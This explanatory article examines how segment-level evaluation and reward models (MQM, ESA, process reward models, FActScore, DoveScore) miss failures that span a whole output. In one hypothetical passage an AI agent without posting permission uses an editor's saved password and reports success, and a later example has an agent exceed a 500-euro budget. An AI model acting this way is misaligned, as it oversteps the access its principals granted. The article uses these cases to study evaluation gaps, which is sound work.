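# Do segment-level reward signals miss failures that only appear across long outputs?

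## Segments, scores and how they are added up

Segment-level evaluation judges a long text piece by piece and combines the results into one number. It is the usual method in machine translation research, where an annotator scores each sentence or paragraph and the average serves as the document's score. Developers of AI systems do something similar when they grade a mathematical solution step by step, or when they check the run of an agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task through a long series of actions. The method makes long outputs easier to evaluate, but it leaves open how to score a fault that doesn't belong to any single piece.

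Suppose a machine translates a six-sentence newspaper article about a city's new bicycle-hire card into English. The original uses one name for the card throughout, but the translation calls it the City Cycle Card in the first sentence, the Urban Bike Pass in the third and the Town Bicycle Ticket in the sixth. Each name is a fair rendering of the original, and each sentence is accurate and fluent. An annotator scores the sentences one at a time, from 0 to 100, and gives them 92, 95, 90, 94, 91 and 96. The average is 93, yet a reader would think the city was selling three products. This invented example simplifies a real case from translation research.

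A segment is the unit that receives one score. Here it is a sentence, but elsewhere it may be a paragraph, a step in a solution or a single action by an agent. Its score is called a segment score whether or not the annotator could see the rest of the text. Aggregation is the rule that turns the segment scores into one number. For the bicycle article, the mean is 93, the sum is 558 and the minimum is 90, while multiplying the scores as fractions gives about 0.65. If one sentence in a long document is bad, the minimum falls to that sentence's score, but the mean barely changes.

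All four rules, however, use only the six segment scores. If a second translation uses one name throughout and its sentences also score 92, 95, 90, 94, 91 and 96, every rule gives both translations the same result, as would any other formula based only on those scores. To capture the difference, an evaluation has to reflect it in a segment score before combining the scores, or record it separately.

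A whole-output judgment is a verdict that someone gives directly on the complete output instead of computing it from segment scores. An editor who reads the whole article and rejects it because of the three names has made one. The verdict can also be a number, such as a mark of 60 for the whole article, as long as it isn't an average of sentence scores.

For some tasks, a judge can also check the end result alone. Suppose a newspaper asks an agent to translate the article and post it on the paper's website. The agent lacks permission to post, finds an editor's saved password, uses it, and replies that the article is online. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and final reply. A judge who passes the run after finding the article on the website makes an outcome-only judgment, which is based on the final answer, reply or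 end state and not on the steps that led to it.

A judge that reads the whole trajectory can still end up scoring only the end state. If it is asked only whether the article went online, the correct answer is yes, even though the judge has seen the password being misused.

### Scoring a translation

Much of the method for scoring translations developed around WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers compare dozens of translation systems and recruit people to judge the output. For several years they mainly used direct assessment, in which an annotator gives a translated segment one number from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked in the 2020 campaign. Annotators could see the surrounding document as they scored each segment against the source text or, for translations into English, against a human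 reference translation. The organisers then averaged the segment scores into document and system scores, using both raw scores and scores standardised for each annotator. A single number is quick to collect, but it doesn't record what the annotator disliked.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) calculates a score from individual errors. In the version that Freitag and colleagues designed, a professional translator highlights each error in a segment, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grades its severity. A major error, which may confuse or mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor error, which is a noticeable imperfection, adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation. Neutral remarks add nothing, and a segment too garbled for anyone to separate its errors scores 25. The annotator marks at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect)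 to 25 (worst). In a trial of weights between 1 and 10 for major errors, 5 gave the best balance between stable system rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. The segment score is the sum of the penalties, averaged over annotators, and segment scores are then averaged to score documents and systems.

MQM covers the fault in the bicycle article because its terminology category includes inconsistent use. Under its guidelines, annotators mark a wording as wrong if it would be acceptable elsewhere but not in the document at hand. The penalty depends on the severity they assign. If the annotator marks the second and third names as minor errors and finds nothing else, the penalties add up to 2, or 0.33 per sentence. A translation with a consistent name and one seriously misread verb would average 0.83 and rank lower. If the annotator marked the two names as major errors instead, the average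 would be 1.67 and the ranking would reverse.

Summing penalties within a segment makes the score depend on the segment's length as well as its quality. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a segment with two major errors, which has a penalty of 10. Repeating the same text and translation doubles the penalty to 20, although the quality has not changed. One mistake that touches several words can also count several times. MQM is also expensive because it needs annotators trained in its categories.

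Their alternative, Error Span Annotation or ESA, drops the categories and keeps the highlighting. The annotator sees the whole document on screen, marks the problematic stretches of each segment as minor or major, and uses a special tag for missing content. Then the annotator sets a slider for that segment between 0, where no meaning survives, and 100, for perfect meaning and grammar. The marking comes first on purpose: it puts the errors in front of the annotator at the moment of choosing a number. For a document of n segments with scores e₁ to eₙ, the document score is the mean:

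E = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) split each segment score into the score the segment would earn in isolation and an adjustment for its context. The formula measures something about the document as a whole only if annotators make that adjustment. The sixth sentence of the bicycle article earns 96 in isolation. An annotator who notices the changing name might take off 20 points, which would lower the document mean from 93 to 89.7, but if the annotator notices it and takes off nothing, the mean stays at 93. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish document-level presentation, which means showing the annotator the full text, from document-level judgment, which ESA assumes will follow.

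Kim and colleagues recount that early attempts to collect one score per document produced low agreement between annotators, so the field settled on scoring segments with the document in view.

ESA's original guidelines mention minor inconsistencies in the description of one slider level, but they do not tell annotators to look for them across the document. Its successor, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), shows annotators several translations of the same document side by side and instructs them to check that technical terms and the like stay consistent throughout. Annotators still score each segment separately. WMT26, the latest edition of the conference (2026), uses this protocol to collect its human scores, with three translations on screen at once.

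WMT segments have also grown longer, from single sentences up to 2024 to units of several sentences in WMT26. This change alone can affect whether an error falls within one segment or across several. If all six sentences of the bicycle article form one segment, the annotator can see all three names together and mark them like any other error. But if the article has forty sentences in eight segments, the names may again fall in different segments, and the error won't be visible within any one of them.

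Human scoring is slow and expensive, so researchers also train models to predict human scores. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built a neural network that converts the source, the machine translation and a human reference into numerical representations, compares them and outputs a quality score. In one version, training minimises the squared difference between the output and a human score for the same segment. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, similarly trained Gemma 3, Google's language model, on human scores collected between 2015 and 2023. A label in the input sets whether the model predicts an MQM or an ESA score. Some metrics of this kind judge a translation against the source alone, without a reference, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*,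 call quality estimation.

Learned metrics depend on what annotators recorded. A metric may accept a whole document as input, but if it is trained on segment scores and annotators didn't lower those scores for the changing name, the human data contain no penalty for it to predict. At WMT26, developers also submit one number for every segment, and the organisers compare those numbers with human scores for segments and for whole systems.

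### Reward models

A reward model scores the output of language models roughly as COMET scores translations. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes, say, eight answers to the same question, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

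The bicycle article shows why the second case matters. Suppose the reward is the mean of the sentence scores, and the candidates are the translation with three names, which scores 93, and a slightly stiffer one with a single name, which scores 91. Selecting the higher reward gives the translation with three names. The editor would reject that choice, even though each sentence score may be reasonable.

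*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by the unit they score. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete response, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. When a PRM scores the third step of a solution, its input also includes the problem and the first two steps. This is similar to an ESA annotator reading from the top of the page, who can react to the second product name only on reaching it. To rank whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores, for example by taking their product or minimum.

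The name "outcome reward model" (ORM) covers two different kinds of model. Some ORMs are trained on people's preferences between complete responses. The usual training method raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. Only the gap between the two counts, so the absolute level of a score has no fixed meaning. If the people who compared the responses weighed everything in them, the score approximates a whole-output judgment. Other ORMs, common in mathematics, take the complete solution as input but are trained on an outcome-only judgment, a label of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A solution in which two mistakes cancel out is therefore labeled 1.

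Step scores are also ambiguous. According to Liu and colleagues, a step's label can represent either its local correctness or its expected contribution to the final answer, and these can differ because a correct step may not help reach the answer. In the newspaper's agent run, using the editor's password makes the article much more likely to go online. A PRM whose labels measure progress toward that result could therefore give the step a high score, while one whose labels measure whether each step is permissible would give it a low score.

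### Four points at which a failure can be lost

A fault has to pass four points before it can affect the final number: the judge's view, the question, the record and the aggregation.

The view is what the judge sees. A proofreader who receives only chapter nine of a novel cannot know that the heroine had a brother in chapter two. Scoring the bicycle article's sentences in isolation hides the three names in the same way, however careful the annotator is.

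A judge that reads an agent's whole trajectory can still leave failures unreported if the question it is given is too narrow. If asked only whether an article went online, it may correctly answer that it did and not mention problems elsewhere in the trajectory.

An evaluation can record only what its form lets the judge enter. An ESA annotator scores each segment but not the document as a whole, so every segment may score highly even when the document has a fault that the form has no place for. If a name changes between segments, for example, the scores reflect it only if the annotator decides which sentence to mark down.

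Averaging segment scores can hide a fault even after a rater has found and recorded it. If a surveyor rates twenty features of a house from 0 to 10 and gives the gas pipe a 0 and everything else a 10, the house averages 9.5. The problem gets worse with length. Taking 30 points off one sentence lowers the mean score of a six-sentence article by 5 points, but that of a sixty-sentence article by only half a point.

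## Failures that no single segment contains

A cross-segment failure is a fault in how the segments of an output relate to each other or to the task. No segment shows the fault when read with its source material but without the other segments or the overall instructions. To test for such a failure, a judge can check whether each segment could appear unchanged, with the same source material, in an acceptable output for this or some other task. If every segment passes and the output is still unacceptable, the failure is a cross-segment one. The bicycle article meets this test because each of its six sentences would fit a translation that used one name for the card throughout.

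### Five kinds of cross-segment failure

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a more damaging inconsistency than the changing name when they had language models write biographies of people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, known from American football, so the biography describes a man who never existed. FActScore, a widely used metric, splits a text into short single facts, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. Wikipedia supports every fact in this biography, so it scores 100%.

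Segments can also come in the wrong order. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence about a fight between John and Marilyn and John's decision to break up with her. If John made the decision before the fight, the sentence is literally compatible with the facts but misleading, because readers will assume that the fight led to the break-up.

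An output may leave out a whole part of what was requested. Suppose a company asks for a report on the benefits and risks of a merger and receives one that covers only the benefits. Each paragraph may be accurate, and an annotator would have no paragraph in which to mark the missing risks. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines a similar loss in groups of language models that discuss facts from a news article. A judge decides whether the facts that remain after the discussion would seriously mislead a reader about the event. If the models have dropped the caveats or the counterevidence, the remaining facts can seriously mislead a reader even when a fair amount of the content is left.

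Some limits apply only to a total. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 500 euros on office supplies and makes fifteen purchases of 40 euros each, which puts it 100 euros over. The thirteenth purchase takes the total past the limit, but on its own it looks the same as the first.

Finally, a report may be coherent but answer the wrong question. For example, a ministry might ask whether a rent cap slowed new building and receive a careful report on whether the cap lowered rents. The sections agree with each other and with their sources, so only a judge who has read the ministry's request can tell that the report doesn't answer it.

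### Local errors that look similar

An early mistake can ruin a long output without being a cross-segment failure. Suppose the second step of a calculation converts 90 minutes into 0.9 hours and the next ten steps use that figure correctly. Every later number is wrong, including the final answer, but a reader could find the error by reading step two alone. A step scorer can catch it by giving that step a low score.

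A rare local error is visible in its own segment, but it barely changes the mean score of a long text. For example, a translated medicine leaflet might have 100 sentences, one of which gives ten times the correct dose. If an annotator gives that sentence 35 and every other sentence 95, the 60-point deduction lowers the mean by only 60/100 = 0.6, from 95 to 94.4. A second translation that is slightly clumsy throughout, with a score of 94 for every sentence, would rank below the one with the wrong dose.

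Taking the minimum instead reverses the ranking, with 35 for the first leaflet and 94 for the second. Changing how the scores are combined doesn't help with the bicycle article, because all its sentences score well.

### Why separate scores cannot reward consistency

Scoring segments separately can miss failures even when annotators are careful and the formula is well chosen. A small example proves this.

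A text has two segments, and a writer can produce each in style A or style B. In style A a card is called the City Cycle Card, and in style B the same card is called the Urban Bike Pass. The texts AA and BB are good because they are consistent, while AB and BA are bad. A judge scores each segment without seeing the other, so the second segment scores A₂ in style A and B₂ in style B, whatever the style of the first. A rule then combines the two segment scores into a total. The proof assumes only that, under this rule, the total never falls when a segment score rises.

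AA and AB have identical first segments that receive the same score, so any difference in their totals must come from the second segment. Ranking AA above AB therefore requires A₂ > B₂.

BB and BA also have identical first segments, so ranking BB above BA requires B₂ > A₂. The two inequalities cannot both hold, so no set of separate scores ranks both good texts above both bad ones.

The sum, product and minimum all satisfy the assumption if no score is negative. In the table, the first segment always scores 90. On the left, the judge scores the second segment alone, giving it 90 in style A and 80 in style B. On the right, the judge scores it with the first segment as context, giving it 90 if the styles match and 60 if they don't. For the product, the scores are fractions.

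| Text | Should rank | Alone: sum | Alone: product | Alone: minimum | In context: sum | In context: product | In context: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | high | 180 | 0.81 | 90 | 180 | 0.81 | 90 |
| AB | low | 170 | 0.72 | 80 | 150 | 0.54 | 60 |
| BA | low | 180 | 0.81 | 90 | 150 | 0.54 | 60 |
| BB | high | 170 | 0.72 | 80 | 180 | 0.81 | 90 |

With separate scores, all three rules correctly put AA above AB but wrongly put BA above BB. Swapping the scores, so that style B earns 90 and style A earns 80, corrects the second comparison but makes the first wrong. If both styles get the same score, all four texts tie. No choice of scores works for the sum, because AA and BB together use each of the four possible segment scores once, and so do AB and BA. The two good texts therefore always have the same combined total as the two bad ones.

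The longer a text is, the less likely a random choice among tied versions is to be consistent. If each of the bicycle article's six sentences can use any of three names, the article has 3⁶ = 729 possible versions, and only three use the same name throughout. If every name is equally good in every sentence, scoring the sentences separately leaves all 729 versions tied, and a random choice among them has a 1 in 243 chance of being consistent. A system that chooses the best version of each segment separately has the same problem.

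A formula can avoid the proof's conclusion by breaking its assumption. Suppose style A always scores 90 and style B always scores 80. A rule that subtracts the gap between the two scores from a fixed number will rank AA and BB highest, but it treats the scores as labels for style rather than measures of quality. It would also penalise a text because one sentence was better than the other.

The right-hand side of the table shows a better way to avoid the contradiction. The judge still scores one segment at a time, and all three rules are unchanged, but the second segment's score now depends on the first segment, so it is no longer fixed for each style. The limit therefore comes from scoring segments without context. Scoring by steps can reward consistency if the judge of each step can see the earlier steps and uses them.

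### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning has a closely related result. In the standard model, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and receives a reward at every step. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) investigated which tasks a designer can express with such rewards.

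The central counterexample from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. This reverses the two-style problem, because the mixed sequences are now good and the uniform ones bad. Swapping the names of the actions in the second state turns one problem into the other. The total is the first step's reward plus the second's, which may be discounted, so two sequences with the same first step can differ only in the second reward. Ranking the good sequence above the bad one for each first step again requires opposite inequalities between the second rewards. Any Markov reward that makes both good behaviours optimal therefore makes both bad ones optimal too. Abel and colleagues also give an everyday example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov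 reward can single out the behaviours that do this.

They prove that such tasks exist whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of trajectories. Changing the discount factor or the movement between states would not help in the two-action example. They also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 at a time, for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of these tasks, so the problem isn't confined to hand-picked cases. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable behaviours differed more from each other. For a given task and environment, a linear program can find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

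The proof by Abel and colleagues covers discounted sums, and the two-style argument also covers the minimum and the product. Both arguments depend on the same missing information. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the state lists only current requests and deliveries, the reward depends on an earlier request that the state omits. Adding the outstanding request to the state makes the reward Markov. For the bicycle article, adding the name that the translation used first would be enough.

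*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that step rewards of a fairly general type, in which a step may also scale all later rewards up or down, can represent preferences only if they are memoryless. This means that if one continuation is better than another, it must remain better whatever step comes first. The two-style preferences break this condition, since style A is the better continuation after A and the worse one after B.

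With the full history available, the restriction disappears. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write u(h) for the value of a history h and define the reward for a further step t as the change in value that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the complete history minus the value of the empty one. Suppose an empty text is worth 0, a single segment 90, a consistent pair 180 and an inconsistent pair 150. The reward for the second segment is then 180 − 90 = 90 if it matches the first and 150 − 90 = 60 if it doesn't, as in the table. Step rewards can therefore reproduce any numerical judgment of the whole output. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward may depend on the entire history, which a judge with limited capacity may not be able to remember.

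Often a much smaller memory is enough. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with a finite number of internal states that changes state as the agent acts, so the same action can earn different rewards after different histories. For the two-style text, the device needs to store only whether the first segment was in style A or B. The office-supplies agent needs a running total, and the merger report needs a checklist of required parts, with a score at the end for any that never appeared. The judge needs the original instructions to catch work on the wrong task. No single method is best for every purpose. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that could express everything the others could and was also easy to optimise with current techniques.

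Fact-checking researchers have tried to restore context in similar ways. For the Hanley problem, Chiang and Lee propose D-FActScore, which groups the facts a reader would take to be about the same person and checks the whole group against one person's Wikipedia page. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three people of that name scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, instead rewrite each fact to include just enough context to identify its subject. Added context makes a segment's score more meaningful, but it can also make it harder to tell which part of the segment the score reflects. For example, a claim that an album came out in 2018 might be rewritten to say that a particular compilation album came out in 2018. If the source confirms the year but doesn't describe the album as a compilation, the checker rejects the whole statement,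 and the correct year looks like an error. In their experiment with two existing rewriting methods, about 6% of claims on average were open to this problem.

### True statements in a false order

Long-form fact-checking offers a direct test of the argument because many of its tools, like FActScore, report the share of facts that are supported, which is the mean of segment scores that are all 0 or 1. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for when splitting a claim into single facts preserves its truth. More elaborate methods don't necessarily solve this problem. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of each fact from a network of retrieved passages, which may support or contradict the fact and may contradict each other. But the network has no direct links between the facts in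 the text being checked, so it does not represent their order.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built to exploit this weakness. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The false version contains only true events but puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and Amy seems to be to blame.

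The benchmark has 1,303 items, each based on a source text and its correct summary. The sources are television transcripts and literary texts that average about 4,200 words. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary by adding the events one at a time, having been told that each happened after the ones before it. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in reversed order, which ranged from 80 to 90% at the easiest of four levels to 5 to 15% at the hardest. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the hardest level reverses three to six of them.

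An evaluator might do well on such a test just by noticing that a summary tells events in an unusual order, which a truthful flashback also does. The benchmark therefore includes paraphrases of every true and false summary that change how the story is told but not what happened or when. Evaluators gave the originals and paraphrases similar scores. Human annotators also checked 200 of the false summaries. At the hardest level, they found that 96% changed the original's meaning and all kept its events intact.

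The results are AUC-ROC scores, which measure the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing yields 50%. The table shows a selection, including DoveScore, the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose.

| Evaluator | What it scores | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | single facts | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
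| AlignScore | sentences | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | whole summary | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | whole summary | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | facts and their order | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as expected, because shuffling true events leaves the share of true events unchanged. GPT-4o-mini is a useful comparison because it also does the checking in FActScore. When it judges the whole summary at once, its average is almost 14 points higher, so it can use the relations between events, though it clearly misses most of what is wrong. The smallest models stay close to 50% even when given the whole summary.

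All of these evaluators use models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the weakness in newer models that judged single scientific claims with all the evidence in view. Ordinary false claims in existing tests get their main point wrong. The researchers wrote claims whose main point was right but which contained an error elsewhere, often in a relation between two pieces of evidence. Eight commercial models rejected these claims 2 to 27 percentage points less often than ordinary false ones. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94.1% to 88.7% on clinical trial reports, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts.

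Missing facts don't seem to explain the drop. When Liu, Rao and colleagues gave the models a list of the relevant individual facts, performance did not consistently improve. It improved when they also explained how those facts fit together. Telling one model to list every part of a claim and check each one made it stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule it had to apply. Stricter instructions led it to reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones.

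DoveScore gives order a score of its own. A language model sorts the content of a summary into events, which happen at a point in time, and descriptions, which don't depend on order. It checks every fact against the source. Then it arranges the confirmed events twice, once in the order that the source implies and once in the order that the summary implies. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs on which the two arrangements disagree. The final formula is:

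DoveScore = α × (share of true events) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of true descriptions)

Here α is the proportion of facts that are events. A summary with eight events and two descriptions, all true, has a FActScore of 1. If 30% of its event pairs are in the wrong order, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

On average DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points, but it beats GPT-4o-mini judging the whole summary by only one point. At the hardest level it falls to 57.9%, behind both whole-summary judges in the table. One possible reason is that the formula barely penalises a single reversal. Eight events form 28 pairs, so if only two neighbouring events trade places, the order score is 27/28 and DoveScore is still 0.97. Yet that one swap can turn a victim into a culprit. Because the order score averages over pairs of events, it dilutes one decisive reversal just as the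 mean dilutes one wrong dose. A few mistakes in checking or sorting the facts could easily outweigh such a small deduction. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step needs the most work. To save computation, their model sorts the full list of events at once instead of comparing them two at a time.

DoveScore also covers only the relation its designers built into it. If a summary of Amy's story left out Mike's violence but reported the remaining events truthfully and in order, its DoveScore would be a perfect 1, barring errors in the checking.

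## Judging sentences and judging documents in translation research

Translation researchers have compared how the same professionals judge isolated sentences and whole articles. A dispute over human parity prompted this work. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their Chinese-to-English system translated news as well as professional translators did. They defined parity as no significant difference between the average scores of the human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations from 0 to 100, one isolated sentence at a time.

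### The 2018 experiment

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the missing context had hidden the machine's weaknesses. They gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. For each text, the raters saw both versions and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four raters judged adequacy, or how well each version expressed the Chinese original, while four others saw only the English and judged its fluency.

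Every rater judged both isolated sentences and complete news articles. The researchers sampled 55 articles and two sets of 120 sentences. In 5 of the articles and 16 sentences of each set, they shuffled the words of one version to catch careless raters. That left 50 articles and 104 sentences per rater. Raters failed to reject the shuffled version in only 1 of 40 article judgments and 5 of 128 sentence judgments. The researchers discarded the sentence judgments of half the raters, whose sentences came from articles they had also judged in full.

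| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Human share of untied choices | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 | 19 | 86 | 86 of 189 (45.5%) | .244 |
| Adequacy | Document | 74 | 22 | 104 | 104 of 178 (58.4%) | below .05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 | 36 | 106 | 106 of 172 (61.6%) | below .01 |
| Fluency | Document | 44 | 57 | 99 | 99 of 143 (69.2%) | below .001 |

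The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the raters had no real preference. On isolated sentences, the adequacy raters chose the machine translation slightly more often, but chance could easily explain that. On whole articles, they preferred the human translation. The fluency raters preferred the human translation in both conditions. On whole articles, they chose the machine translation less often (22% instead of 32%) and declared more ties, but they did not choose the human translation any more often.

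Läubli and colleagues then looked at articles for which the sentence ratings were mixed but raters clearly preferred the human translation as a whole. One of them is the real case behind the invented bicycle article. It is a six-sentence article about a new app, which the human translator calls "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation has "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". This example isolates the consistency problem less well than the invented one, because the original names WeChat and "Twitter" is therefore wrong even in isolation. A bilingual rater could catch that error in a single sentence, but a fluency rater, who never saw the Chinese, could notice a problem only by comparing sentences.

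### How much weight the result can bear

Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on an article's adequacy only 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.13. One rater never declared a tie, while another declared 15 in 50 articles. The raters had no guidance on how serious different errors were, so they probably had different ideas of what makes a translation better.

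The adequacy result also rests on only 50 articles, because the 178 comparisons come from four people judging the same set. If each article counts once, by majority vote, the human translation wins 25 and the machine translation 16, with 9 ties. The same statistical test then gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the preference could be due to chance. The fluency result is stronger. The majority favours the human translation in 33 articles and the machine translation in 12, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

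The individual raters' counts lend some support to the idea that context made the difference by exposing the machine's errors. The two adequacy raters whose sentence judgments counted chose the human version in 46% of untied sentence comparisons and 58% of untied article comparisons. The two whose sentence judgments were left out, because they had access to the surrounding articles, chose it in 56% and 59%, respectively. With only two people in each group, the difference between the groups could also reflect the raters' tastes.

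The machine translated one sentence at a time, so it could keep a name consistent only by chance. Läubli and colleagues gave this as one reason the gap widened on whole articles. A current language model can read the entire article before translating and can at least see the name it used earlier, so the size of the 2018 gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for such a model.

More context does not always produce better translations. *A Test Suite and Manual Evaluation of Document-Level NMT at WMT19* (Rysová et al., 2019) compared five English-to-Czech systems, two of which translated several sentences together. Linguistics students checked connectives such as "because" and "therefore", and Czech word order, which depends on what the reader already knows. The two context-aware systems did no better than the rest. They correctly placed subjects that introduced new information in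 27 of 35 cases, while two sentence-by-sentence systems did so in all 20 of theirs. These numbers are small, and the study did not examine pronouns or gender in detail.

### The 2020 follow-up

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) repeats the 2018 comparison with a second human translation of the same articles. A different agency had produced this translation and edited it heavily for fluent English, losing some of the original's content. This time, judging whole articles did not increase the human translation's advantage on adequacy. Raters preferred the machine in 35% of isolated sentences and 41% of whole articles, while their preference for the human version rose only from 47% to 50%. Among untied choices, the human share fell slightly, from 57% to 55%. Document-level judgment therefore doesn't always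 favour a human translator. It seems to have done so in 2018 because that human translation was more accurate than the machine's.

The follow-up also tested other parts of the parity claim. When raters ranked translations one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring source sentences in view, two professional translators put the human version significantly ahead of the machine. Three language-technology researchers did not. The origin of the texts mattered as well. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which tend to be simpler, and on those the human advantage disappeared. Läubli and colleagues drew up five recommendations for anyone assessing parity:

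- Choose professional translators as raters.
- Evaluate documents instead of sentences.
- Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy.
- Avoid heavy editing of the human translations for fluency.
- Use texts originally written in the source language.

WMT adopted two of these in 2019, switching to original source texts and showing raters the surrounding document. In its larger English-to-Czech test, a system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it. The gap in average standardised scores was 11 to 22% when annotators scored segments alone, 24% when they scored segments with the document in view, and 39% when they scored whole documents. Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used only a handful of raters, one language direction and news text, so this second language pair adds useful support. The WMT results also separate two changes that the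 2018 experiment made together. Showing raters the document widened the gap only a little, and asking them to score the whole document widened it much more.

### Errors that appear only in context

One member of the 2020 team classified the errors in 150 sentences, reading each in its document, to find out what the raters might have been reacting to. Only 12 of the machine's sentences contained an error in the "context" category, such as a pronoun with the wrong gender. The two human translations had 6 and 9, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong words were a larger problem, appearing in 85 of the machine's sentences and in 51 and 52 of the human ones. Most of the machine's extra errors therefore lay inside single sentences, yet raters who judged isolated sentences had shown no preference for the human version. Reading the whole article may have helped raters partly by making local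 errors easier to recognise.

*BLONDE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found far more errors that depend on context. Eight professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 80 chapters from Chinese web novels. They distinguished errors that spoil a sentence on its own from errors that break its coherence with other sentences. A sentence could have both, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

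| Type of error | Sentences (of 2,632) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 17.1% |
| Sentence-level | 1,351 | 51.3% |
| Document-level | 1,893 | 71.9% |
| – Inconsistency | 1,695 | 64.4% |
| – Ellipsis | 534 | 20.3% |
| – Ambiguity | 193 | 7.3% |

There were errors in 2,181 sentences. The sentence-level and document-level counts add up to 3,244, so 1,063 sentences (3,244 − 2,181) had both kinds. The other 830 sentences with document-level errors had no sentence-level errors. These 830, nearly a third of the text, would have passed a check of each sentence on its own.

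Inconsistency mostly concerned names and tenses. In one passage, a woman named Qiao becomes "Joe" three sentences later. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so a system that translates each sentence separately may switch between "was" and "is" within the same scene. Ellipsis causes trouble because Chinese often leaves out a subject that English requires, so the system has to guess between "he" and "she". Ambiguity arises when one Chinese word has several English equivalents. The verb *kan* can mean "look", "see" or "watch", so "What are you looking at?" is a reasonable translation of a question on its own, but the reply is a film title, *The Avengers*, which shows that the speaker meant "watching".

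These errors affected 72% of the sentences in the novels but 8% of the machine-translated sentences in the news articles. The texts and systems differed, and so did the rules for counting errors, which readers need in order to interpret either figure. The 2020 team used its context category only for errors that did not clearly fit elsewhere, and put some inconsistent names under named entities. Jiang and colleagues counted every sentence with an inconsistent name or tense.

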